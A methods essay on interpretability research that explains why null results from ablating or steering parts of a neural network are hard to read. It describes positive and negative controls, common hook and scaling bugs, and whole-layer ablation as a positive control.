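# Positive controls for ablation and steering experiments on neural networks

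## Why an intervention with no effect is hard to interpret

In ablation and steering experiments, a researcher alters one part of a neural network while it runs and measures whether the output changes, to find out what that part does. If the output changes, the part had some influence on it. If the effect is zero or too small to distinguish from zero, the researcher has a null result. The part may matter little, or the experiment may have been unable to show an effect. To tell these cases apart, researchers can run a positive control, which is a test that ought to produce an effect. For experiments on a single part, one candidate is to switch off every part of the same kind in one layer, using the same code, prompts and measurement. This whole-layer ablation has no settled name, and few papers describe it explicitly.

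Switching off one attention head, a small unit inside a language model, may barely change the model's accuracy on a task, even if switching off that head together with others lowers accuracy sharply. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a preprint about locating groups of heads that work together, reports an example. The intact model scored 0.843 on the preprint's probe task. It scored 0.831 with head 3 of the first layer off, and exactly the same with a random set of heads from that layer off, so this comparison gives no sign that head 3 does anything in particular. But with head 3 and three other heads off, accuracy fell to 0.151, close to the 0.129 that remained with all 16 heads in the layer off.

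Switching off the four heads one at a time lowers accuracy by 0.012, 0.036, 0.071 and 0.247, which adds up to 0.366. Switching off all four together lowers it by 0.692, so the single-head results badly understate the group's effect. These results still don't show whether head 3 contributes to that effect, because the experimenters did not switch off the other three heads without it, and those three may account for the whole drop. A researcher who had only the drop from 0.843 to 0.831 would know much less.

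### What the researcher alters and measures

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that list. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which works on each token separately. Neither overwrites what it receives. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step for layer *l* as

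$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where *a* is the output of the attention block and *m* the output of the MLP. The running sum *z* is the residual stream. Every later layer reads from it, and after the last layer the model converts it into a score for each possible next token.

An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Huang (2026) explains in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that GPT-2 concatenates the outputs of a layer's heads and multiplies the result by one matrix before adding it to the residual stream. Before the multiplication, each head has its own slice of numbers. Afterwards, every number can contain something from every head, so ablation code that overlooks this removes the wrong thing.

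A component is any part that a researcher can intervene on: a neuron, a head, a whole layer, a learned feature, or a direction in the space of activations, the numbers that the network computes during a run. Ablation replaces the component's output with a value that removes its normal contribution. Zero is the simplest choice. The component's average over a dataset is another, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends it as less likely to create activations that never occur in normal operation. McGrath and colleagues insert the outputs that the same layer produced on other prompts. To ablate a direction, the researcher subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along it. If *h* is the activation and *v* a vector of length one, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives the rule as

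$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, whereas ablation removes one. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tries to change the language a model writes in by adding αΔ*d* to the activation. Here *d* is the direction, Δ is the average distance along it between the source and target languages, and α is a strength that the experimenter sets between 0 and 30. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes both methods in one formal framework. Fixing a component at a set value means replacing the rule that computes it with a constant, while the rest of the model runs as before. The paper's broader definition covers any edit that turns the old rule into a new one, which includes steering.

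The researcher also needs an output metric, a number computed from what the model produces. It might be accuracy, or the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The effect of an intervention is then

effect = mean metric in the normal run − mean metric in the altered run

so a positive effect means that the metric fell. In the example above the effect of ablating head 3 is 0.012. (McGrath and colleagues subtract the other way round, which flips the sign.) Huang applies the formula to log-probabilities on a task in which GPT-2 small has to continue a repeated word sequence. The five heads with the largest effects on one half of the examples had a mean effect of 0.412 nats on the other half, which means that ablating one of them cut the probability of the right word by about a third. For five heads picked at random the average was 0.029 nats.

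Ablating a single attention head usually has an effect near zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes a 2019 experiment in which Michel and colleagues ablated the 144 heads of BERT, an older language model, one at a time and found that most contributed very little on the tasks tested. This gives researchers some reason to believe a null result, but a broken experiment also produces nulls, and researchers who expect a null may not notice the fault.

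### Five readings of the same number

When the effect is near zero, at least five explanations are open.

- The component is unimportant. Strictly, this means unimportant for one behaviour, on the prompts tested, with everything else in the network intact.
- The intervention was inert: it could not have changed the measured output, because the code never touched the component, touched it in the wrong place, or applied too weak a change.
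- The metric could not register what happened. A model that already gets every answer wrong cannot lose accuracy. In that extreme case the metric itself makes the intervention inert, while a merely coarse metric shows large changes and hides small ones.
- Other parts compensated. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers in a model with 7 billion parameters partly made up for an ablated attention layer within the same run. This is self-repair, and because of it they warn against taking a weak ablation effect as proof that a component is unimportant.
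- The sample was too small. Conan (2025), in *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics*, gives the usual target for clinical trials as an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, and an experiment on a few dozen prompts may fall far below that.

Readers can easily underrate the problem of too few prompts, because running more takes little compute and they assume somebody did. If a model gets about 84% of 1,000 prompts right, the standard error of its accuracy is roughly 0.012, the same as the whole effect of head 3. Using the same prompts in both runs reduces the uncertainty in the comparison, but an accuracy drop of that size still needs a confidence interval before anyone calls it zero or nonzero.

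Several of these explanations can hold at once. A head may have a modest effect, but later layers may compensate for half of it and a coarse metric may hide the rest. Trying more interventions does not always help. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) looked for a local mechanism behind interference between two learned skills, and none that it tested was sufficient to explain the loss. The paper concludes only that those interventions failed, not that the mechanism must be spread across the network. Huang concludes that neither a positive nor a null result from single-head ablation is "self-certifying".

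### Positive and negative controls

Laboratory scientists routinely face this problem. A chemist who tests river water for lead also tests a sample to which she has added lead and a sample of pure water. The sample with added lead is the positive control. If the instrument reads zero for that sample, a zero for the river water is not evidence that the river is free of lead. The pure water is the negative control, which should produce no specific effect. A high reading for it would mean that something other than the river water is raising the readings.

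Interpretability papers use negative controls fairly often. *Steering the Language Axis* adds random directions, scaled to the same size as the steering vector, to check that a change in the output comes from the specific direction and not from any disturbance of that size. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablates a direction in a model where it had already failed the paper's validation test. If behaviour had changed there too, the ablation would have been disturbing the model in some general way.

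A negative control is supposed to have no effect, so every ambiguity listed above applies to it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* addresses this by checking whether its control, the ablation of a random direction, changed the output at all. The ablation left the behaviour under study in place, but 42 of 50 generated texts differed from the unaltered run in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other.

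Explicit positive controls are harder to find. *Representation Without Control* (2026) includes one for steering. The main experiment steered Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, along a direction that separates realised outcomes from ones nominally still open. This only weakly influenced the model's wagers. The experimenters then ran a test, which they labelled a positive control, of whether the same kind of steering could shift the model's direct judgement about which sort of outcome a prompt described. This is a sensible check, but it doesn't exactly match the main experiment, because it used a direction computed from all the data instead of the training part, different steering strengths, and a different output measure. Some of its prompts also contained the instruction twice by mistake. Success would show that this kind of steering can change the model's output, but not that the wager measurement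 could have detected a change.

### Assay sensitivity

The FDA's text of ICH E10, the July 2000 international guideline on choosing control groups in clinical trials, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to "distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". If a drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have shown that it does. A finding of no difference is evidence against the drug only if the second possibility has been ruled out.

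The guideline lists ways in which a trial loses this ability, and some apply to networks almost unchanged. Patients may not take the drug, just as ablation code may run without altering anything. Patients may also tend to get better on their own, which leaves no room for the drug to improve matters, just as a saturated metric leaves no room for a change. The guideline also notes that sponsors who hope to show a difference have a strong incentive to find errors, since most errors hide differences, while sponsors who hope to show no difference have much less. A researcher who expected a head to be irrelevant, and finds that ablating it changes nothing, has a similarly weak incentive to look for errors.

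The guideline suggests a remedy, which is a trial with three arms: placebo, a drug already known to work, and the new drug. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the trial was able to detect a benefit and the new drug showed none. For a network, the three arms would be a normal run, an ablation that should certainly hurt performance, and the ablation of the component in question. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because the known drug usually has about the strength that people hope for from the new one, whereas ablating a whole layer may have an effect many times larger than ablating any single head could. Strength matters because even well-controlled trials can miss small effects. The guideline names conditions, including depression and anxiety, in which such trials cannot regularly show that drugs that undoubtedly work beat a placebo, because the effects are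 small or variable and patients on placebo improve a lot.

### Lesion studies

Neuroscientists silenced brain areas long before anyone ablated attention heads, and one of their disputes shows how much good controls can strengthen a null result. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) trained monkeys to judge which way a pattern was moving and answer with an eye movement. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) closely tracked the animals' choices, and many researchers thought they computed the decision. Katz and colleagues silenced the area with a drug in 21 sessions. Sensitivity to the motion fell by 3.7%, which they could not distinguish from no change.

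The experiment included controls for the obvious objections, and its null result is very well supported by the standards of most ablation papers. Electrodes next to the injection site confirmed that the drug had silenced the neurons. The same drug in the middle temporal area, which processes visual motion, cut sensitivity by 68.5%, so the task and the analysis could detect a deficit. In a separate free-choice task, LIP injections made the animals choose targets on the opposite side less often, so silencing LIP did affect behaviour. Saline injections and sham procedures served as negative controls.

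*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found an effect. Jeurissen and colleagues silenced roughly one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had, and looked at the first 100 trials after the injection. All four monkeys became biased against choices on the side opposite the silenced area. The bias faded over a few hundred trials, although the neurons stayed silent. It was also weaker in later sessions in the three animals that received the same drug. Katz and colleagues had looked for signs of compensation and seen none. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections missed many of the relevant neurons, which would have made the effect smaller and the recovery faster. They also point to differences between the tasks. The two papers partly agree, since the later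 one found a shift in bias but no consistent loss of sensitivity. But the earlier controls, which had ruled out an inert drug and an insensitive task, could not rule out partial coverage or quick compensation. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a negative result from inactivation does not exclude a causal role for the silenced tissue.

A large effect can also mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares interventions in brains and in networks. In one of its cases, suddenly silencing a song region in the zebra finch disrupts singing at once, while birds with a permanent lesion there soon recover. The paper's explanation is that sudden silencing disturbs circuits further downstream, so the effect exaggerates the region's own role. In mice, by contrast, the paper describes a planning area where activity recovered after experimenters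 silenced one hemisphere, but did not recover by the end of the waiting period after they silenced both. Silencing only one hemisphere would have hidden the fact that either one can do the job.

Networks are easier to work with than animals in some ways. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers can measure and manipulate the variables of a deep learning model with perfect precision, so an ablation need never miss part of an attention head. The weights also stay fixed during an ordinary ablation, which rules out the slow relearning that the monkeys showed over days. Later layers could still compensate within a single run, since they all receive the altered residual stream.

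### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much each doubt weakens a null result. In an invented example, a researcher thinks before the experiment that there is a 50% chance the head is unimportant. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that her intervention is inert, in which case it returns a null whatever the head does. If the intervention does work, it returns a null for 95% of unimportant heads and 20% of important ones.

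An unimportant head then gives a null with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.965, and an important one with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Since the two cases started out equally likely, the probability that the head is unimportant, given a null, is 0.965 / (0.965 + 0.44), or about 0.69. The null should also make her more suspicious of her code, because it raises the probability that the intervention was inert from 0.30 to about 0.43.

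Now suppose a positive control convinces her that the intervention works. The 0.3 drops out of both sums, and the probability that the head is unimportant rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.2), or about 0.83. This still assumes that a working test misses only 20% of important heads. If later layers compensate for much of the damage, or if the effects are small relative to the noise, the test might miss 70% of them.

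| State of the experiment | Chance of a null if the head is unimportant | Chance of a null if the head is important | Probability that the head is unimportant, after a null |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May be inert (0.3), otherwise misses 0.2 of important heads | 0.965 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Not inert, misses 0.2 of important heads | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Not inert, misses 0.7 of important heads | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

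In the bottom row, the researcher's code works, but the result moves her only from 0.50 to 0.58, so she has learned very little. She would have been better off with the doubtful code and the sensitive test. A positive control with a very large effect can rule out the top row, but it cannot show which of the other two rows she is in. She would also need to know how often the test misses an effect as small as one head's, and switching off 16 heads at once is a poor guide to that rate.

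## How an intervention can fail to reach the measured output

In the invented example, the researcher thought there was a 30% chance that her intervention was inert. She can lower that figure by tracing the intervention from her code to the score she reports. The code may never run, or it may edit the wrong numbers. The edit may come too late or be too small to affect the score. An edit that changes the model's output may still leave the score unchanged.

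Some of these faults produce a null result, but others produce a convincing effect that comes from a different component. Researchers are less likely to notice the latter because the experiment appears to work.

### Hooks that change nothing

Most ablation code relies on hooks. A hook is a function that the researcher attaches to one module of the network, such as an attention block, to intercept the module's activations during a run. In PyTorch, the library behind most language-model research, a forward hook runs after the module has computed its output. According to PyTorch's reference page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, if the hook returns a new value, that value replaces the output. If the hook returns nothing, the next layer receives the original output.

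A hook can compute an ablation and leave the model unchanged without raising an error. In Python, the line `output = output * 0` creates a new array of zeros and assigns it to the name `output` inside the hook. The model still uses the original array unless the hook returns the new one. The similar-looking line `output[:] = 0` writes zeros into the original array, so the ablation takes effect.

According to an older version of the same PyTorch page, a forward hook can overwrite a module's input, but this has no effect on the module's computation, which has already finished. To change the input, a researcher needs a pre-hook, which runs before the module does.

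The hook also has to run. PyTorch triggers hooks when code calls `model(x)`. Calling `model.forward(x)` performs the same computation but skips the hooks, as a reply in the forum thread *Any different between model(input) and model.forward(input)* points out.

Compilation can have the same result. PyTorch can translate a model into faster code, and Constable (2023) writes in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* that this feature used to ignore hooks altogether. It now runs hooks attached before compiling. By default, though, it doesn't check whether hooks are added, changed or removed later, because checking would slow the model down. Suppose a researcher compiles GPT-2 small, runs it once for a baseline, and then attaches a hook to each of the 144 heads in turn. She may be running the unaltered model all 144 times. If she instead compiles with a hook in place and then removes it to get her baseline,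 the baseline may still contain the ablation, in which case the difference will again be zero. A setting turns the checks on.

The documentation does not always predict whether a hook will run. In the forum thread *Distributed Data Parallel doesn't remove hooks*, a user quotes a warning that most hooks stop working when PyTorch spreads a model's training over several processors, but reports that theirs still work. A researcher can check whether a hook runs in her own setup by putting a counter inside it.

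If the metric is a log-probability, an effect of exactly zero is a useful warning sign that the intervention did not reach the output, because removing even a trivial head should change some decimal place. An unchanged accuracy is less informative, since accuracy often stays the same when the underlying probabilities change. An inert hook can also appear to have a tiny effect, because some hardware gives slightly different results each time it runs the same model. Huang avoided this problem by using an ordinary processor, and independent reruns of all three configurations reproduced the saved results byte for byte, apart from the time stamps.

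Sometimes the hook works but the model was loaded incorrectly. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a preprint on failures of language-model agents, lists five bugs that its experimenters found in their own software. In one, the code that loaded OLMo-3 left an attention weight unfilled. They caught it by comparing last-token activations across different prompts, which should have differed but were identical to the last bit. The preprint notes that probes and interventions on those activations would have produced a spurious conclusion. Some ablations would probably have given a null result, because if a component has the same output on every prompt, replacing that output with its average over prompts, or with the output from another prompt, changes nothing.

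### Which tokens the edit touches

When a model generates text, it first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill. This pass stores intermediate results for later use and produces the scores for the first new token. The model then generates the remaining tokens one at a time. A hook may act during prefill, the later steps, or both, and the researcher has to know which.

A user of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, tried to reduce its errors by making it attend more strongly to the image, but only in the later steps. In the PyTorch forum thread *LLaVA Steering*, the user reports that the model still answered yes when asked about a dog that was not in the picture. A reply to the same post on the Hugging Face forum, also titled *LLaVA Steering*, suggests that the steering started too late, because the first token often decides a yes-or-no answer and the model computes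 the scores for that token during prefill. These posts are informal, but the explanation follows from the order of the computation. The same steering could still affect a long image description, where most of the text comes after the first token.

An edit made only to the prompt can still influence the tokens a model generates, because new tokens draw on the prompt through attention. In vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, users can supply their own embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens. A reply in the forum thread *Custom edit on the embedding out* explains that this does not change the embeddings of newly generated tokens, so the edit can affect them only through attention. *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, a research blog post, deliberately restricts steering to the prompt, on the hypothesis that editing fewer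 tokens does less harm to the model's general knowledge.

A prompt-only ablation therefore still has an effect, but it may be weaker than the researcher believes. If she says she removed a head, readers will assume the head was missing throughout the answer. Some libraries make it easy to intervene throughout generation. CoAI Research, for example, documents a way to apply a steering vector at every generation step.

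An ablation can also miss some of the tokens within a single prompt. In Stanford NLP's *Introduction to pyvene*, a tutorial for an intervention library, the example "Set Activation to Zeros" runs GPT-2 on "The capital of Spain is" and zeroes the output of the first layer's MLP at position 3, which is the token for "Spain" because counting starts at zero. At the other four tokens the MLP works as usual. The example is correct for what it does, but a researcher who copied it and reported that she had ablated the first MLP would have ablated it at only one of the five tokens. If the information she cared about was at another token, she might well find no effect.

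### Zeroing the wrong slice

Huang's study of GPT-2 small began with an audit of existing ablation code. The code ran and changed the model's output, but it did not ablate the intended head.

Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers for every token, and the matrix that mixes the resulting 768 numbers is called the output projection. If *c*ₕ stands for the numbers from head *h*, *W*ₕ for the part of the matrix that acts on them, and *b* for a constant, then

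$$a = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_h c_h + b$$

Setting *c*₃ to zero before the multiplication ablates head 3, because it removes the term *W*₃*c*₃, head 3's entire contribution to the 768 output numbers. The code that Huang audited instead zeroed 64 of the 768 numbers in the output *a*. Those 64 numbers contain contributions from all 12 heads, and the other 704 still contain head 3's contributions.

Suppose head 1 produces 2 and head 2 produces 5, and the projection outputs their sum and difference, (7, −3). Removing head 1 means replacing its 2 with 0 before the projection, which gives (5, −5). Zeroing the first slot of the projection's output instead gives (0, −3), which removes part of each head's contribution and keeps the rest.

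Huang compared the two methods on the word-copying task, in which the model reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and must predict the fourth. Huang used each method on 100 examples to measure how each of the 144 heads affected the log-probability of the correct word. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.057), so the wrong method was not even a rough approximation of the correct one. The five heads that appeared most important under the correct method were heads 0, 7 and 10 of the first layer, head 3 of the second and head 0 of the last, and none of them was in the wrong method's top five.

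The average disagreement per head was 0.067 nats. Huang calls this comparable to the effect of the top five heads, which seems generous because that effect was 0.412 nats, about six times as large. The 0.029 nats for heads picked at random is a better comparison, although positive and negative effects partly cancel in that figure. For an ordinary head, the error from using the wrong method was probably larger than the effect being measured.

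Huang found the same result on DistilGPT2, a smaller model in the same family, with 72 heads. The correlation was 0.001, and the top-five lists again had no head in common. Huang did not test other architectures, but the arithmetic above applies to any model that mixes its heads with an output projection before returning the result.

Huang's software tests confirm that the misplaced hook changed the model's scores while leaving the input to the projection untouched. Checking only that the intervention changes something would therefore miss the error. Repeating the experiment on new examples may not reveal it either, because the hook removes the same slice each time and could give quite consistent results. A whole-layer ablation would also look normal, since zeroing all 12 slices of the projection's output removes everything the heads contributed, just as zeroing all 12 slices of its input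 does.

More specific tests catch the fault. On a small GPT-2 configuration, Huang checks that the correct hook zeroes the requested head's 64 numbers and leaves the rest of the projection's input unchanged. Another test removes the hook and checks that the output exactly matches the original. Both tests run before the main experiment.

With the hook in the right place, the results were stable. Rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves of the data had a rank correlation of 0.974. Huang also drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets matched to the selected five by layer. None had an average effect as large as that of the selected heads. Huang tested only zero-ablation, without repeating the experiment using average values, and acknowledges that some of the effect could come from putting the model in a state that never occurred in training.

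A hook can also be in the right place but read activations in the wrong form. Another bug in *Human Interventions as Labels* involved a dictionary of learned features that its makers had trained on the raw activations of Google's Gemma models. The measurement software preprocessed the model's weights in a way that changed those activations. A reconstruction error of 8.65 prompted an audit, which found the mismatch. After the repair, the error was 8.58, but this measure was unsuitable for the experiment's design, so it could not show whether the repair had worked.

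### Edits that come too late

An edit can affect only what the model computes afterwards. If a researcher trains a probe (a small classifier) to read a property from the activations in layer 6, ablating a head in layer 8 will not change the probe's accuracy. This is easier to overlook when a script loops over every layer but always takes the score from the same middle layer.

Whether an edit can reach the measured output depends on its position as well as its layer, because only attention blocks carry information between tokens, and in GPT-2 they never carry it backwards. In the sentence about Spain, an edit to the first layer's MLP at "Spain" can reach the prediction after "is", because eleven more attention blocks follow. The same edit in the last layer affects only the model's prediction of the word after "Spain", because no attention block follows it. A researcher who makes this edit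 in each layer in turn and measures the final prediction will therefore find an effect of exactly zero in the last layer, regardless of how important that layer's MLP is.

Some software catches some of these failures. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices*, a guide to another intervention library, says users must access layers in the order the model runs them. Accessing an earlier layer after a later one raises an error. Ordinary PyTorch hooks don't raise this error, and no library can determine which token the researcher means to read the score from.

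A late edit can also reach the output but have only a weak effect. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, steered a 32-layer Llama 3.1 model using features that a separate network had extracted from its activations. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and to have little influence in late ones. This was their qualitative impression, as they lacked the resources to measure it thoroughly.

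### Too weak, then too strong

A steering strength that works in one model may do nothing in another. Zolfaghari (2026) ran into this problem in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. She trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers to questions and one on plausible wrong answers. She took the difference between the two versions' average activations as a direction, scaled it to length one, and added it to the activations of the version trained on correct answers. If the direction helped to cause wrong answers, adding it should have produced more of them.

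She trained one of the models three times with different random seeds, which brought the total to seven runs. In a pilot with a fixed coefficient, two of the seven showed an effect of exactly zero. She then expressed the coefficient as a multiple of the average norm of each model's activations at the steered layer, and the exact zeros disappeared.

Differences in activation norm may explain the two zero results. The average norm was 30.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and 126.0 in Gemma-2-9B. Zolfaghari does not report the pilot's coefficient or say which two runs gave zero, but a coefficient of 10, for example, would add a vector about 33% as long as the typical activation in the Llama model and only 8% as long in the Gemma model. A change that small can leave the highest-scoring token the same at every step, and a model that always picks that token then writes exactly the same text.

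| Model | Mean activation norm | Coefficient of 10 as a share of the norm | Wrong answers at −2 norms | Wrong answers, no steering | Wrong answers at +2 norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 | 35% | 57% | 45% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 33% | 55% | 53% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-2B (first of three runs) | 100.0 | 10% | 53% | 48% | 57% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 108.3 | 9% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
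| Gemma-2-9B | 126.0 | 8% | 58% | 43% | 62% |

The last three columns contain Zolfaghari's results after the change of scale, from 60 questions per condition. They are not good evidence that the direction does anything specific. Subtracting the direction should have made wrong answers rarer, but subtracting two norms did not do so in any run. In most runs it made them more common, as did adding the same amount. This is probably because the steering was damaging the text. In the examples she inspected, the unsteered models gave coherent answers, while the steered ones often repeated a word or short string dozens of times. Her measure classed an answer as wrong if it resembled the wrong reference answer more than the right one, and that comparison means little when the answer is gibberish.

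So the scaling removed the exact zeros but did not produce a usable experiment. A strength of one norm already adds a vector as long as the activation itself, and she tested no strengths between zero and one norm. She draws no conclusion about whether the direction has a causal role, and suggests trying smaller steps next.

Scaling by the average norm is also a fairly crude remedy, since inputs to the same model differ. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which a fixed coefficient steered some inputs too little and others too much. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) measures how far the activation moves between a correct prompt and a shuffled one, and rescales the steering vector to that distance for each example. If steering still works at that size, its effect does not depend on moving the activation further than the change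 of prompt would.

For learned features, the right coefficient varies as well. Ronge and colleagues used 2 to bring coffee into a sentence about drinks, 10 to make the output mournful, and 15 to fill it with "would have". They describe their method as taking the feature's normal output and adding a multiple of it. If the software does literally that, every coefficient gives an exact null on a token where the feature is inactive, because any multiple of zero is zero.

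Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had found that steering with coefficients between −5 and 5 did little harm to a model's scores on a general knowledge test, and took this as a safe range. Ronge and colleagues also point out that the scores may have held up because the steering had little effect.

A setting not usually seen as a strength control can also limit an intervention's strength. One exploratory experiment, described on a research forum, used models that narrow training had taught to give bad medical advice. The experimenter tried to repair them by copying in activations from the original models. A search chose which components to copy, rejecting any that lowered the model's score on unrelated science questions beyond a set limit. With the limit tuned on Qwen2.5-7B, the search chose 17 attention heads and the repair mostly worked. With the same limit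 on Llama-3.1-8B, the search stopped at five components and the advice hardly improved, so the method appeared not to transfer.

The Llama model's science score was on a smaller scale, so the old limit had severely restricted the search. With a looser limit, the search continued to 14 components. An automated judge, blinded to which model wrote each answer, rated 19 of the repaired model's 30 answers safe, compared with 3 for the unrepaired model and 24 for the original. The first null result was therefore clearly due to the limit and not to Llama, though the exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the experimenter used one random seed and tried 13 configurations on Llama.

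### What accuracy hides

An intervention can work as intended all the way to the model's output and still not change the score. Huang's two tasks were at opposite ends of the accuracy scale. GPT-2 small solved 99.5% of the copying problems but none of 200 simple additions, such as 7 + 12.

Accuracy was already 0.0%, so an ablation could not lower it. An ablation could still lower the log-probability of the correct sum, which averaged −7.44 nats, a typical probability of about 0.06%.

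The problem is less obvious when accuracy starts at 99.5%, because it can still fall a long way and will register a large loss. But accuracy measures only whether the right word ranked first, not by how much. On the copying task, the right word had an average log-probability of −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. Ablating one of the top five heads would typically lower that to about 29%. With the rest of the probability spread over tens of thousands of other tokens, a word with 29% can easily still rank first. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might then record no effect for a head whose ablation cut the right word's probability by about a third.

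DistilGPT2 had the same floor on arithmetic but scored 90.0% on copying, so a near-perfect copying score is specific to the larger model.

The floor could also have led Huang to a false positive. To test whether the top five heads matter for copying in particular, Huang subtracted the effect of ablating them on arithmetic from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so the ablation must also have lowered log-probabilities on arithmetic by about 0.27 nats. Arithmetic accuracy was already at the floor and could not have shown this drop, so any fall in copying accuracy would have looked like evidence that the heads specialise in copying. The log-probabilities supported that claim only weakly (p = 0.078), and a larger run with 500 examples per task supported it even less (p = 0.274). On DistilGPT2 the evidence for specialisation was much stronger (p = 0.001).

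Log-probability can change without any change in the text that a user would read. If the claim is about behaviour, the researcher needs to measure the behaviour as well, and the scoring code can then introduce errors of its own. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, the software that ran the agent failed to stop at the marker that ends the model's turn, so an action that should have read "d1" came out as "d1user". This lowered the unedited model's score and made every edit look better than it was. In an ablation experiment, the same bug would have left the score less room to fall.

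## Running a whole-layer ablation as a positive control

Many faults that stop an intervention from having any effect apply equally to every head in a layer. A hook that never runs leaves all 16 heads unchanged, and an accuracy of zero cannot fall however many heads the researcher ablates. So if ablating one head has no effect, she can use the same code to ablate the whole layer. A large drop in the score rules out several of these faults, but if the score still doesn't move, she can conclude very little from the single-head result.

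### The procedure

The steps below are for attention heads, but neurons in an MLP work the same way.

1. Run the model without any intervention and record its score on a fixed set of prompts. This is the baseline.
2. Run the intervention code on every head in the layer, but write back each head's original activations. This is the no-op control. Any change in the score comes from numerical noise or a bug.
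3. Ablate the target, which may be one head or several.
4. Ablate every head in the layer, changing nothing in the call except the list of heads.
5. Ablate several random sets of heads from the same layer. Each set has as many heads as the target and none in common with it.
6. Check whether the whole-layer effect exceeds a threshold written down before step 1. If it does, compare the target's effect with those of the random sets and the whole layer.

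A whole-layer ablation takes very little compute on a small model. Huang reran the entire GPT-2 small study, including a separate ablation of each of the 144 heads, in about 200 seconds on a laptop-class processor.

### What the no-op control measures

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, copied a layer's activations back into the run they came from and measured a difference of exactly 0.0. They also compared their hooked model with the ordinary one on 48 items, and no raw score differed by more than 0.00006. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, ran the same kind of control, which they called a "null patch", and found no measurable change. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) calls its version a "plumbing control".

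Some no-op controls exercise more of the code than others. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes two for an image generator. One installs a wrapper that only calls the original code, and the other installs the full intervention code with its switch turned off. Over 100 images, both gave output identical to the baseline in every pixel. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), the hook at its neutral setting returns the same object it received, so the scores match to the last bit. These tests show that installing the code doesn't change the output, but they skip the part that edits the activations. A researcher who instead extracts each head's activations and writes them back unchanged will also notice if they end up in the wrong place.

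A no-op control cannot show that the hook runs, because a hook that never runs also leaves the output unchanged. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a training experiment with hooks meant to remove certain directions from the activations. If the hooks had never run, the result would have looked like ordinary training, so the experimenters counted how often the hooks ran and rejected any run with a count of zero.

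Differences of exactly zero are realistic only when both runs use the same hardware and settings. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always taking the highest-scoring token. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

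With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, the standard deviation was 1.71 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, both standard deviations were essentially zero. A researcher might run the baseline in batches of 32 and the ablation in batches of 8 because her hooks use a lot of memory, and she could then mistake this noise for an effect of the ablation.

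### What must stay the same

The whole-layer ablation tests only the call that the researcher widened to cover the whole layer. If she ablates single heads with her own hook but switches off the layer with a library function, a large drop shows only that the library function works. The baseline should also use the same code. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, the normal and ablated runs both use the hooked version of the model and differ only in whether the hooks are installed.

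Keeping the prompts fixed is harder in a conversation, because an ablation changes the model's first reply, which the model then reads before writing its second. That preprint therefore compared only questions that the model answered correctly in both runs. Ablating a whole layer may leave few such questions.

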